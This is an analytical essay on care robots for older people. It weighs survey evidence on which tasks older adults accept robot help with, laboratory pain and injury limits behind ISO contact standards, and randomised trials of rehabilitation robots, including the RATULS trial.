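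凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026), a Chinese news report on care robots in Japan, says that Japanese care workers lift patients about 40 times a day on average. It describes lower back damage as the occupational disease of the trade but gives no injury rate. In 2023 the number of care workers in Japan fell to 2.126 million, the first drop since the country's long-term care insurance began in 2000. Demand is projected to reach 2.72 million by 2040, which would leave a gap of about 590,000 if the workforce stayed at its 2023 level. Japan would need to add roughly 37,000 workers a year to close that gap, but it added 487 in 2024.

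Robots that only fetch and clean could ease a shortage of this kind by freeing staff hours, but they wouldn't reduce the number of lifts. If a home used the saved hours to run with fewer carers, each remaining carer would spend more of the day lifting, unless a hoist took the weight. A no-contact rule could therefore make the staffing figures look better while putting more strain on carers' backs.

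### Chores from robots, washing from people

Older people who can look after themselves mostly agree with the makers' division of labour. In *Older Adults’ Acceptance of Assistive Robots for the Home*, Mitzner, Smarr and colleagues surveyed 21 people in Georgia aged 65 to 93. The researchers showed them a video of the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, told them to assume it could do each task as well as a person, and asked who should help with 48 tasks at home. The scale ran from 1 ("only a human") to 5 ("only a robot"), with 3 meaning no preference.

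The participants leaned towards the robot for 28 of the tasks. Raking leaves scored 3.81, fetching objects 3.76 and cleaning the kitchen 3.71. They leaned towards a human for personal care. Dressing scored 2.38, eating 2.29, bathing 2.24 and shaving 1.95. When asked which five tasks they would choose if the robot could do only five, no one chose a personal care task.

Touch doesn't explain the whole pattern, so these scores are weaker support for a no-contact rule than they appear. The lowest score, 1.90, went to cooking, which requires no contact with anyone. Entertaining guests scored 2.00, and phoning family and friends scored 2.29, the same as being fed. These people seem to have wanted humans for whatever felt personal or sociable, and some of that involves touch. None of the 21 had any limitation in bathing or dressing, so they were guessing how they would feel about help they didn't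 currently need.

In *Older users' acceptance of an assistive robot* (Beer, Prakash and colleagues, 2017), 12 older adults watched a PR2 robot deliver a medicine bottle, learn to work a light switch and tidy a table. Afterwards they were more open to robot help with 18 of 58 tasks, though they still preferred people for personal care. The demonstrations included no washing or dressing, so the study can't show whether seeing a robot wash someone well would have changed that preference. The participants worried more about the robot damaging their homes than about it hurting them. This overconfidence worried Beer and colleagues, and it would matter a great deal for a robot that touches skin.

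Large opinion polls are less favorable to care robots of every kind. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* (Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues, 2023) cites two such polls. In the Eurobarometer, a survey of nearly 28,000 people in the European Union, most respondents were uncomfortable with robots providing services and companionship for older people. In an American poll, most people did not want a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative.

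Pew Research Center (2017) asked Americans about a robot that would do chores, test vital signs, dispense medication, call for help in an emergency and make conversation. The description did not mention washing, dressing or lifting, so people who said no were turning down something close to a no-contact robot. Their most common reason was that it would reduce human contact, a concern that forbidding the robot to touch people would not address.

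### People who already depend on others

People who need help now answer differently. In *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, Lee, Yeung and colleagues (2024) asked 385 older people in Hong Kong about the same 48 tasks. They grouped participants using the Katz index, which covers six activities. The 197 independent people could do all six alone, and the 90 dependent people could do at most two. As in Georgia, the researchers asked everyone to imagine a robot that performed as well as a human.

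| Task | Georgia (Mitzner and colleagues) | Hong Kong, independent | Hong Kong, partly dependent | Hong Kong, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 2.24 | 1.86 | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| Walking | 2.55 | 2.98 | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| Dressing | 2.38 | 2.51 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Shaving | 1.95 | 2.31 | 2.86 | 3.11 |
| Brushing teeth | 2.48 | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.08 |
| Washing or combing hair | 1.95 | 2.40 | 2.96 | 2.89 |
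| Eating | 2.29 | 2.48 | 2.33 | 2.38 |

*Average scores, where 1 is "only a human", 3 is no preference and 5 is "only a robot".*

Preferences about bathing changed most with dependence. Independent people wanted a human, while dependent people leaned towards the robot, and the level of dependence accounted for about half the variation in the answers. Most of the other shifts were smaller and ended near "no preference". Preferences about eating didn't change at all. Lee and colleagues didn't measure why, but meals are often social, and people who can't feed themselves may also fear choking.

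Interviewers for the Hong Kong study approached people in public places, so even those who needed help with at least four basic activities had been able to get there, presumably with a companion. People who never leave the house may feel differently. The study also excluded people diagnosed with cognitive impairment. Each person answered only once, so the difference between dependent and independent people's answers doesn't show that people change their minds when they become dependent.

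Schönmann and colleagues reached a similar result by experiment. They asked 1,273 Americans online to imagine moving into a care home where either a human or a robot looked after them. Each person rated their comfort from 0 to 6 in two scenes, one in which the carer helped with personal hygiene and one in which the carer brought a glass of water. For hygiene, the average was 3.93 with a human and 3.37 with a robot. For water, it was 4.84 and 4.06. The researchers had expected the gap between human and robot to be wider for hygiene, but it was narrower, because people were also much less comfortable having a human help with hygiene than bring them water.

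Among the 114 participants who said they needed nursing care, comfort didn't differ significantly between human and robot in either scene. But only 57 of them read about each kind of carer, too few to show that they were equally comfortable with both. When the researchers allowed for older participants' greater dislike of the robot, the effect of needing care on the difference in comfort between human and robot was no longer statistically significant in the hygiene scene, though it remained so for the glass of water. The experiment adds modest support to the Hong Kong bathing result, which is stronger evidence.

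### Why the answers differ

Shame probably explains part of the shift on bathing. Someone who has never needed help may imagine a bathing robot as cold machinery, while someone who is washed every morning by her daughter or a stranger compares the robot with that person. Schönmann and colleagues point out that a machine may spare people some of the embarrassment of having another person see their body and its failures. That benefit would shrink if a remote operator were watching, as can happen with 1X's NEO, a possibility that none of these questionnaires included.

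People also dislike being a burden. In *Robotic Services Acceptance in Smart Environments With Older Adults*, all the participants had tried robots that did jobs such as taking out the rubbish. All said they would share their lives with a robot if they could no longer manage daily tasks, and many preferred that to having their children care for them.

Carers can misjudge what help people want from a robot. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, older people who had met a humanoid robot rated it more highly as an assistant and companion than professional carers did. The differences concerned general roles and tasks such as finding lost items, so they are weak evidence about washing, but they are a reason not to let staff answer for residents.

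The Korean researchers asked older people as well as staff, and the two groups wanted different things. Of 104 people aged 65 and over who lived in the community, 32.7% wanted safety checks while they used the bathroom or bathed, the most popular item, and 30.8% wanted help getting to the bathroom at night. A sensor could do the checks, and a light and a clear path would let people make some of the night-time trips without help. According to The Korea Daily, 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies. More of them, 41.3%, worried that robots would be difficult to use, and 29.8% feared that fewer people would visit. Many of these respondents may not yet need physical help, but a robot that washed people by default would be wrong for the roughly one-third who objected to touch.

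None of these surveys set out to recruit people with severe paralysis, such as Henry Evans, an American who cannot move his limbs or speak and who has tried a PR2 robot at home. Their situation differs from that of a frail 90-year-old because many have a clear mind, will need care for decades and strongly want to direct it themselves. Averages from healthy pensioners are therefore a poor guide to what they would accept.

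Almost all the preference data also concern hypothetical robots. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study and both American checklist studies were told to assume that the robot was as skilled as a human. A woman who would rather have a robot than a nurse bathe her, if the robot were just as good, hasn't agreed to a robot that is slower and sometimes drops the sponge. Her answer also can't show whether the robot would leave her cleaner or less often stuck in bed, which only a trial can measure. Beer and colleagues found that preferences changed after a single two-and-a-half-hour session, so they could easily change again after a month of daily use or one painful mistake.

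The 48-task checklist covers shaving, pruning and changing light bulbs, but it also omits using the toilet and getting out of bed. Soiled clothes are among the most common consequences of unmet need in the United States, and getting out of bed is one of the tasks for which Brazilians most often lack help. The checklist studies therefore have no data on whether older people would prefer a person, a robot or whichever could come first for these two kinds of help, where a no-contact rule may do the most harm.

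## Laboratory measurements of pain and injury from contact

In the checklist surveys, researchers asked older people to imagine a robot with a human carer's skill. A real robot may press too hard or move too fast, and laboratory tests can measure how much force and speed the body tolerates. Most of this work concerns factory workers, because factories were the first places where robot arms worked beside people without safety cages.

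The research mainly produced a table of contact limits, the greatest force or pressure that a standard allows on each area of the body. ISO first published the table in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), ISO carried the limits unchanged into Annex M of its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-2:2025. The limits are meant to ensure that accidental contact causes no injury and no more than the onset of pain.

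### Pressing on volunteers until it hurts

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz experiment funded by Germany's statutory accident insurers. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports tests on 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66, 40 of them metalworkers. The researchers held each body part still and pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against it, raising the force steadily until the volunteer signalled that it had begun to hurt. They did this three times at each of 29 places on the body.

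The force that caused pain varied widely between volunteers. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons (N), about the weight of a 1.5 kg bag of flour. The most sensitive tenth felt pain below 9 N, and the least sensitive tenth only above 26 N. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 N. Ten volunteers developed a total of 16 small bruises across 12,047 measurements.

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* that ISO's pressure limits correspond to the 75th percentile of pain thresholds. At that level, three in four volunteers already feel pain, though the pain is slight and the volunteers could end it at once.

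The standard also contains force limits, which have a weaker basis. It needs both pressure and force limits because a small, hard contact hurts by concentrating pressure, while a broad, soft one hurts through its total force. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, plot the permitted force as a line that rises with contact area until it reaches a cap, then stays flat. The Mainz experiment supplied the slope of that line. ISO took the caps from a survey of older literature that nobody had checked by experiment.

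Behrens and colleagues, at a Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg, tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body to replace the unchecked values. They used a hard square probe and a soft round one 30 mm across. For clamping, an operator turned a crank that drove the probe into the skin at 1 mm per second, and the volunteer released it with a hand switch. For impacts, a pendulum weighing about 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the same spot repeatedly, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". Sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds kept people from tensing before a blow. No one was injured. Earlier small studies suggest that bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the force at which pain begins.

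The team also repeated the Mainz method on 11 people, and the Mainz pressures were on average nearly three times as high as theirs. At the abdomen, the 90th percentile was 335 N per square centimetre in Mainz and 49 in Magdeburg. The Magdeburg group was small, and both laboratories had to estimate the pressure at the edges of the probe, where their sensor film did not reach. But in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men and obtained values much closer to Magdeburg's. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, healthy men also began to feel pain below ISO's limits, though the most they could bear was above them. The pressure limits, the only part of ISO's table based on tests of volunteers, may therefore be too high even for healthy people.

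Women also had lower thresholds than men at many of the places tested, and Behrens and colleagues calculated their proposed limits for a workforce that is 70% male. Their limit for clamping at the breastbone is 80 N, but the same statistical model gives about 50 N for a group of only women, who are the majority of residents in most care homes.

### Clamping, impact and the face

People can tolerate more force in a brief contact than in a sustained one. For contact lasting less than half a second, ISO allows at least twice the force or pressure it allows for sustained contact. In the Magdeburg tests, people tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force from a blunt impact as from blunt clamping, so ISO's doubling is slightly generous.

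The ISO limits do not allow any impact to the head or neck, according to slides by Fraunhofer IFF (2019). The physicians who advised the Magdeburg team did not allow any tests on the neck muscle, because a load there could affect nearby nerves and make a volunteer faint and fall.

The table below lists ISO's force limits beside the Magdeburg proposals for blunt contact. The ISO limits come from *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023).

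| Body area | ISO, sustained | ISO, brief impact | Behrens and colleagues, clamping | Behrens and colleagues, impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face (jaw muscle) | 65 N | Not allowed | 40 N | 70 N |
| Forehead | 130 N | Not allowed | 110 N | 150 N |
| Chest (breastbone) | 140 N | 280 N | 80 N | 110 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 60 N | 90 N |
| Forearm (muscle) | 160 N | 320 N | 100 N | 170 N |
| Hand (back) | 140 N | 280 N | 150 N | 250 N |

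*The places in brackets are where the Magdeburg team pressed; ISO's force limits apply to the whole area.*

Feeding, shaving and brushing teeth all involve contact with the face, where the limit for sustained force is 65 N, about the weight of 6.6 kg. That is far more force than a carer would use to shave someone's cheek. A shaving robot could stay well below the limit and still be unbearably rough, because the limit marks the point where accidental contact starts to hurt and was not meant as a standard for good handling.

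### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot can't predict exactly how hard an accidental blow will be, but it can control its speed. ISO therefore converts the force limit into a speed limit with a simple model, which Zanella and colleagues derive step by step.

In the model, the robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, and the body part is a mass m_H, initially still. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the soft tissue. As the spring compresses, the robot slows and the body part speeds up. The force is greatest when both move at the same speed. Since momentum is conserved, that speed is m_R·v / (m_R + m_H).

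By then the two masses have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is ½μv², where μ, the "reduced mass", combines the two masses:

μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

All of that energy is now in the spring. A spring pressed with force F stores F²/(2k), so setting the two amounts equal and solving for v gives the greatest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

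v = F / √(μk)

For the chest, ISO gives a body mass of 40 kg and a stiffness (k) of 25 N per millimetre, or 25,000 N per metre. ISO's rule of thumb for a robot's moving mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of anything it carries. For an empty-handed 30 kg humanoid, such as 1X's NEO, with its whole body in motion, that is 15 kg. The reduced mass (μ) is then 1 / (1/40 + 1/15), or 10.9 kg, and √(μk) is about 522. With the 280 N that ISO allows for a brief impact, the top speed is 280/522, or 0.54 metres per second, which is about 2 km/h and less than half of normal walking speed.

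The permitted speed falls in direct proportion to the permitted force, so a robot would have to move proportionally more slowly around a frailer person. Nobody has measured how much force a frail chest can take from a robot, so the 55 N in the last two rows below is an assumed value, half of the Magdeburg value.

| Person struck on the chest | Permitted force | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, ISO's limit for brief impact | 280 N | 0.54 m/s |
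| Healthy volunteers in Magdeburg | 110 N | 0.21 m/s |
| Frail person, assumed to tolerate half of that | 55 N | 0.11 m/s |
| The same person with her back against a chair or mattress | 55 N | 0.09 m/s |

The last row uses a different model as well as a different force. Part of a blow's energy normally goes into pushing the body away. Someone lying in bed or sitting against a chair back can't recoil, so the model treats her mass as infinite and μ rises to the robot's full 15 kg. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO has no separate calculation for a trapped body part and recommend this one. This case is exceptional in a factory, but people in care often sit or lie against something while others wash or dress them.

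These speeds are rough estimates. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, report that ISO's stiffness values come from the same unchecked survey as its force limits, and warn that combining new limits with old stiffness values gives wrong results. The lower rows of the table combine them in this way. An older person's ribcage may also be stiffer than a younger person's, which would lower the speed further.

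Care would still be possible even at the lowest speed. At 0.09 m/s, an arm takes five or six seconds to reach half a metre across a bed, which is too slow for an assembly line but tolerable for someone having her back washed. The speed limit alone is therefore a good reason to make robots move slowly near frail people, but not to ban contact.

The formula uses the robot's speed relative to the person. If a frightened resident jerks forward into the arm, her movement adds to that speed, and a robot already at its limit will exceed it. The formula also covers only the first instant of contact. A slow robot that keeps pushing can still build up a crushing force, so it needs a separate limit on how hard its motors may press.

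### The head injury criterion

The head injury criterion, on which 1X says NEO scores below 250, comes from car safety. Researchers in the United States developed it around 1970 from laboratory data on skull fractures, and engineers calculate it from the acceleration of a crash-test dummy's head:

HIC = the maximum of (t₂ − t₁) × [average acceleration between t₁ and t₂]^2.5

The acceleration is in multiples of gravity (g) and the times are in seconds. The engineer picks the stretch of the recording that gives the highest score, usually up to 15 or 36 milliseconds long. The exponent of 2.5 makes a short, violent blow count for much more than a long, gentle one. US car rules allow a score of up to 700 over 15 milliseconds for a dummy the size of an average man.

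A head that accelerates at a steady 49 g for 15 milliseconds scores about 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, and its speed changes by about 7 metres per second (26 km/h). A shorter, harder blow can reach 250 with a smaller change in speed, but a blow from a soft robot moving at walking pace or slower will usually score well below that. The score is useful for ruling out a violent blow to the head, but other injuries are more likely with a slow, padded robot.

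The score does not measure crushing. A head trapped between a robot's arm and a wall hardly accelerates, so the score could be close to zero even as the skull breaks. A test of only the robot's blow also does not cover injuries from the person then falling and hitting the floor. The formula leaves out drag on the skin and twisting of the head, which can tear veins around the brain.

### Crash tests, clamping and sharp edges

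In the late 2000s, Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center had a lightweight robot arm strike a dummy at a car-crash test centre, then studied heavier industrial arms. Blows to a head that was free to move scored low on the head injury criterion, even when the robot was heavy. The two-body model helps explain this, because once the robot is much heavier than the head, the reduced mass μ is nearly equal to the mass of the head, and extra robot mass adds little force. However, even a light arm could seriously injure someone by slowly clamping them against a wall.

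In 2022, Paez-Granados and Billard, two of the researchers who criticised ISO 13482 for neglecting bystanders, ran a service robot into adult and child dummies at 3.1 metres per second. They found that both an adult and a child would risk severe head injury from hitting the ground after the collision. A care robot would move much more slowly, but an unsteady 85-year-old can fall after a push that a healthy adult would absorb with one step, and the contact limits in ISO's table don't account for balance.

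The risk of injury also depends on the shape of the object making contact. ISO's limits assume blunt or slightly rounded surfaces. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that, in earlier experiments on tissue samples, these limits were too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp or edged object clamped a body part. When the body part was free to move, serious skin injury required impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher. A washing robot therefore needs rounded fingers and must be able to detect when it has pinned an arm against a bed rail.

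*Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber, Haddadin and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,080 tests of glancing blows on pigs' feet, a stand-in for human hands. The team struck the feet with a metal wedge, an edge and a thin sheet at 1 to 2 metres per second. Glancing blows caused fewer injuries overall than the head-on blows in earlier studies. They caused 80 skin cuts at the steeper of the two angles tested and 27 at the shallower. But they also caused skin abrasions, which the earlier head-on tests had not, with 31 cases at the shallower angle and 19 at the steeper.

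The result is reassuring for factories, but much of the contact in care slides across the skin, as when a carer wipes a back or pulls a sleeve up an arm, and scraped skin is a more likely injury than a cut tendon. The pigs' skin was also 1 to 6 mm thick, while the skin on the back of a human hand averages about 2.3 mm and becomes thinner and weaker in old age.

### What changes with frail people

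ISO did not write these limits for care. The scope of ISO 10218-2 excludes healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments, consumer products, and lifting or transporting people (ISO, 2025). It also excludes hazards that arise when "the public or non-working adults have access". The Mainz researchers cautioned that their results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people". The Magdeburg volunteers had to be of working age and pass a medical examination, which excluded most of the people a care robot would serve.

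The limits also apply only to incidental contact, while a care robot may touch someone on purpose for 20 minutes every morning. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, a review of how to test therapy robots, states that the limits do not suit older people or patients and that little is known about acceptable forces for continuous contact.

ISO's method relies on pain coming before injury, so a robot whose contact stays near the pain threshold should do no harm. This was true for the healthy volunteers but may not be for old people, whose skin and bones are weaker and who may feel pain less.

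With age, the outer layer of skin thins and its attachment to the layer beneath weakens, so a sideways pull can separate the two. This wound, called a skin tear, is common in care homes, and a firm grip on a forearm can cause it. The experiments behind the limits could not have predicted skin tears because the probes pressed straight into the skin. The Magdeburg clamping device measured force in only one direction, so it could not measure the effects of sideways force.

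Someone with osteoporosis can break a rib or a hip under a load that would only bruise a younger person, and pain at the skin is a poor guide to the strength of the bone underneath. Blood thinners make bruises larger and can make a modest knock on the head cause dangerous bleeding, so a head-injury score acceptable for a healthy driver may be far too high for an old man on these drugs.

Diabetes, a stroke or a spinal injury can reduce or remove feeling in a limb. A person without feeling in her foot will not notice a robot crushing it, so a robot that relies mainly on her complaints may not stop. Even without such conditions, older people may feel pain only at somewhat higher pressures. Park and colleagues found that men under 30 had thresholds 3 to 33% lower than men between 30 and 50, while the Mainz researchers found that age mattered little. Neither group tested anyone old enough to show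 what happens in old age. If pain thresholds do rise with age while skin gets weaker, a limit based on an older person's pain would be higher than a young worker's, when it should be lower.

These results may not apply to people with dementia. Every volunteer knew what was about to happen, kept still, and could stop the machine at any moment. Residents with dementia may not understand why a machine is touching them. They may pull away or grab the robot, and may be unable to say that it hurts. A safe force for them would have to allow for their sudden movements, and someone or something else would have to watch for signs of pain.

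Duration matters most for pressure sores, which form when steady pressure cuts off the blood supply to the skin, often over a bone such as the heel or tailbone. The pressure that can close the smallest blood vessels is often quoted as 32 mmHg, or about 0.4 N per square centimetre. The Magdeburg limit for clamping at the breastbone with the hard probe is 50 N per square centimetre, more than a hundred times as much. The first figure matters over hours and the second over seconds, so a robot that supported a resident's heel for an afternoon could stay within the industrial limits and still give her a sore. A harness, sling or exoskeleton cuff therefore needs a limit on time as well as on force.

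Since 2020, some researchers have studied robot touch in older people, but they have measured comfort and stress rather than how much force hurts. *Delivery of pleasant stroke touch via robot in older adults* examines how comforting strokes feel. Researchers in Karlsruhe had a humanoid guide older people by touch as they walked. movisens' *Can humanoid robots guide older adults while walking*, a summary by the company whose sensors they used, reports a positive response to gentle contact and a marginal rise in heart rate. Makers cannot use either result to determine how hard a robot may hold a thin forearm.

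Without such measurements, engineers have to guess. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation for testing robots that wash people. To be cautious, the team multiplied the Magdeburg limits for clamping by 0.35, which gives 35 N for the forearm and 21 N for the abdomen. The best of their three control programs completed 102 of 140 simulated tasks, but only 79 when it also had to touch the right body region and stay within the force limits. These added requirements are useful because they expose programs that finish the job by pressing too hard. But the factor of 0.35 is not based on measurements of frail people, and the team checked its simulated body against a care-training manikin, which lacks skin that could tear.

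The missing measurements are the sideways force that tears aged skin, the pressure a given patch of skin can bear for 10 or 30 minutes, and the stiffness of an older chest or arm. Researchers could not ethically get all of them by pressing on frail volunteers until it hurt. They could test donated tissue from older people and use force-sensing gloves to record how hard carers press during an ordinary wash. The recordings would show what forces residents already receive every day, though not what force would injure them. A robot could begin well below those everyday forces.

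## Controlled trials of rehabilitation robots

Laboratory tests have not established how much steady force frail skin can bear, but therapists have been strapping patients into robots since the 1990s. Researchers have compared robot training with other treatment in more than 140 randomised trials. Most participants were recovering from a stroke, and many were younger than typical care home residents.

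### How the machines hold and move a patient

A patient using MIT-Manus, the arm-training robot in the largest trial, sits at a table with her forearm strapped into a support and tries to move a handle towards targets on a screen. Separate modules train the shoulder and elbow, the wrist and the hand. If her arm stops or goes off course, the motors move it towards the target, and they help less as she improves.

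The force stays low because the robot behaves like a spring stretched between the hand and the place where the hand should be, which engineers call compliant control. The pull equals the distance between those two points multiplied by a stiffness set in software. With an illustrative stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the robot pulls a hand that is 5 cm off course with a force of 10 N, about the weight of a 1 kg bag of sugar. A stiff industrial robot would keep to its path and push as hard as its motors allowed, which could hurt a patient whose muscles went into spasm.

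Robots for retraining walking also have to deal with the patient's weight. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2020) describes two designs that stay in one place. In an exoskeleton such as the Lokomat, the patient hangs in a harness over a treadmill while a motorised frame cuffed to the legs moves them. An end-effector robot such as the Gait Trainer holds mainly the feet and moves them along the path of a normal step. In both, the harness can take part of the patient's weight, which reduces the load on the legs and prevents a fall.

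A wearable exoskeleton such as ReWalk has motors at the hips and knees, and the user balances with crutches. Outside the clinic, the user normally has no overhead harness and so can fall.

Mechanical stops also prevent the machine's joints from bending too far, even if the software fails. But they work properly only if the machine's joints line up with the patient's. A human knee doesn't turn around one fixed point as a hinge does, so some misalignment is unavoidable. The cuffs then slide against the skin, and the frame can twist the leg. There are no agreed limits for continuous contact, so safety depends heavily on a therapist who fits the cuffs, watches the patient and can stop the machine.

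### What the pooled trials found

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has pooled the stroke trials for both arm function and walking. *Electromechanical-assisted training for improving arm function and disability after stroke* (Mehrholz, Pohl and colleagues, 2018) combined 45 trials of 24 devices, with 1,619 participants. Cochrane still listed that version as current in August 2026. It updated the walking review, *Electromechanical-assisted training for walking after stroke*, in May 2025, and that review now covers 101 trials with 4,224 participants.

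| Outcome at the end of training | Trials (participants) | Effect of the robot | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily activities, arm training | 24 (957) | 0.31 standard deviations better | High |
| Arm function | 41 (1,452) | 0.32 standard deviations better | High |
| Arm strength | 23 (826) | 0.46 standard deviations better | High |
| Walking without help | 51 (2,148) | Odds 1.65 times as high | Moderate |
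| Walking speed | 73 (3,043) | 0.05 metres per second faster | Moderate |
| Distance walked in six minutes | 42 (1,966) | 11 metres further | High |

Because the trials used different scales, the arm results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much patients' scores vary. These effects are small to moderate by the usual convention.

The most useful gain is in independent walking, which the reviewers define as covering 15 metres without help or supervision, with a cane if necessary. If 30 in 100 patients would have managed this anyway, odds 1.65 times as high would raise the number to about 41. This agrees with the reviewers' estimate of one extra independent walker for every nine people treated. For a care home, this could matter more than any change in walking speed, because a resident who can walk to the toilet alone doesn't have to wait for staff. The reviewers consider the gains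 in speed and distance too small to count as real increases.

It is unclear whether the gain in independence lasts. Only eight trials, with 569 participants, measured it again later. Their combined estimate was similar (1.64), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.77 to 3.48, which is consistent with no effect. Some participants could already walk independently at the start, which makes the pooled figure harder to interpret.

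Another pooled analysis, *Effectiveness of Robot-Assisted Gait Training in Stroke Rehabilitation*, is more favourable. It reports a gain in walking speed of 0.47 standard deviations across 12 studies, and a gain in balance of 4.6 points on a 56-point scale across ten. Cochrane's estimate for speed deserves more weight because it draws on six times as many trials. Labruyère (2022) points out in *Robot-assisted gait training* that trials have not shown stationary gait robots to be better than comparable therapy, and that some clinical guidelines advise against using these robots.

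People in the robot groups were no more likely to drop out in either Cochrane review, and no more likely to die in the walking trials. Mehrholz and colleagues also call adverse events rare in the arm trials, but they say the trials seldom described such events, so this is weaker evidence of safety than a careful count would be.

### The RATULS trial

*Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)* (Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial that enrolled 770 people at four centres in the United Kingdom between 2014 and 2018. The largest trial in the arm review had 127 participants. The average age in RATULS was 61, and half the participants had had their stroke more than 240 days earlier. Most could do very little with the affected arm, and the average score was 8.4 on a 57-point test of grasping, gripping, pinching and reaching.

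The researchers assigned 257 people to the MIT-Manus robot and 259 to an enhanced therapy programme in which a therapist helped them practise everyday tasks they had chosen as goals. Both groups had 45-minute sessions three times a week for 12 weeks, with the same therapists, on top of their usual care. The other 254 received usual care only.

The main outcome was "success" on the arm test after three months. Success required a gain of 3 points for the most disabled patients and 6 for the least disabled, because a small gain means more to someone who starts with almost no movement.

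| | Robot training | Enhanced therapy | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at three months | 44% | 50% | 42% |
| Success at six months | 47% | 54% | 44% |
| Daily activities at three months (Barthel index, 0 to 20) | 15.5 | 15.9 | 15.3 |
| People with a serious adverse event | 15% | 13% | 8% |
| Average cost over six months | £5,387 | £4,451 | £3,785 |
| Quality-adjusted life-years over six months | 0.212 | 0.229 | 0.212 |

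None of the differences in success was statistically significant. The odds of success were 1.17 times as high with the robot as with usual care, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 1.96. With a 42% success rate under usual care, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 34% to 59% with the robot. The trial therefore gives no good reason to expect a worthwhile benefit, though it doesn't rule one out.

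Rodgers and colleagues attributed none of the serious adverse events to the treatments. They think the rate was higher in the robot group because staff saw those patients three times a week and so heard about more events. The enhanced therapy group supports this explanation, since its rate was nearly as high and no robot touched its patients.

The trial had some weaknesses. One in five people in the usual care group left before the main assessment, mostly because they were disappointed with their allocation, compared with one in ten in the other groups. Others in the usual care group may have looked for extra therapy elsewhere, which would have hidden some of the robot's benefit. The assessors were not supposed to know which treatment each person had received, but they found out for 21% of the robot group. If that influenced their scores, it probably made the robot's results look better.

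The robot was also poor value. Robot training cost £1,602 more per person than usual care and produced no more quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), each equivalent to a year of life in full health. Enhanced therapy may have produced slightly more QALYs than usual care, but each additional one cost £74,100, compared with the £20,000 to £30,000 that British health authorities are usually willing to pay.

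A therapist attended every robot session, so the robot saved no labour. An earlier American trial of the same machine, run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), put the cost of treatment at $5,152 with the robot and $7,382 with equally intensive human therapy. But its main analysis assumed that two patients used the robotic equipment at once. Robots like this are likely to save money only if a therapist can safely supervise more than one patient at a time.

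### Why a null result and positive reviews can both be right

The pooled trials compared arm robots with various alternatives, including other therapy, sham treatment and no treatment. If the robot group gets extra hours of practice, it may improve because of the practice rather than the robot. In the VA trial, patients who trained with the robot did better than patients who received usual care, but no better than patients whose therapists took them through similar movements for the same amount of time. A French trial of a different arm device also found no advantage over self-directed exercise of equal length.

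Extra practice cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the RATULS robot group had plenty of it. They attended a median of 35 of their 36 sessions and trained for about 23.5 hours, more than the 20 hours that earlier reviews associate with better arm function. Too little training is therefore not an obvious reason for the null result, although even more might have worked.

The choice of measure explains more of the difference between RATULS and the reviews. The most common measure of "arm function" in the Cochrane review was the Fugl-Meyer motor score, a 66-point scale that tests whether a patient can make particular movements, such as bending the elbow. The RATULS robot group did score higher than the usual-care group on this scale, by 2.8 points at three months and 2.5 at six. Clinicians usually look for 4 to 5.25 points before they call a change important. The 2.8-point difference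 is about 0.15 standard deviations, roughly half the pooled effect on arm function. So RATULS and the reviews both found that robot training improves movement a little, though the improvement was smaller in RATULS.

The Cochrane review and RATULS differ more on daily activities. Barthel scores in RATULS had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so Cochrane's standardized effect of 0.31 would mean a gain of about 1.1 points. RATULS's robot group gained 0.18 points over usual care, which could easily be chance. Both figures are below the 1.85 points usually considered important. The enhanced therapy group did slightly better than the robot group, gaining 0.70 points over usual care.

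Rodgers and colleagues suggest that patients didn't find the robot's exercises meaningful and didn't learn how to use their improved movement at home. The robot programme trained one arm along set paths and didn't include gripping or pinching, whereas everyday tasks such as making a sandwich take two hands. Enhanced therapy covered such tasks directly and also had people use their arms for balance and for getting up from a chair. About 70% of the participants scored 7 or less on the arm test at the start, and some probably had little chance of recovery with any treatment.

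I put more weight on RATULS than on the pooled estimate for daily activities, because small trials tend to give unstable results and RATULS compared the robot with a serious alternative.

Tests of a dressing robot should count how often people end up dressed, because a patient who can bend her elbow a little further may still be unable to put on a cardigan.

### Damage to skin, joints and bones

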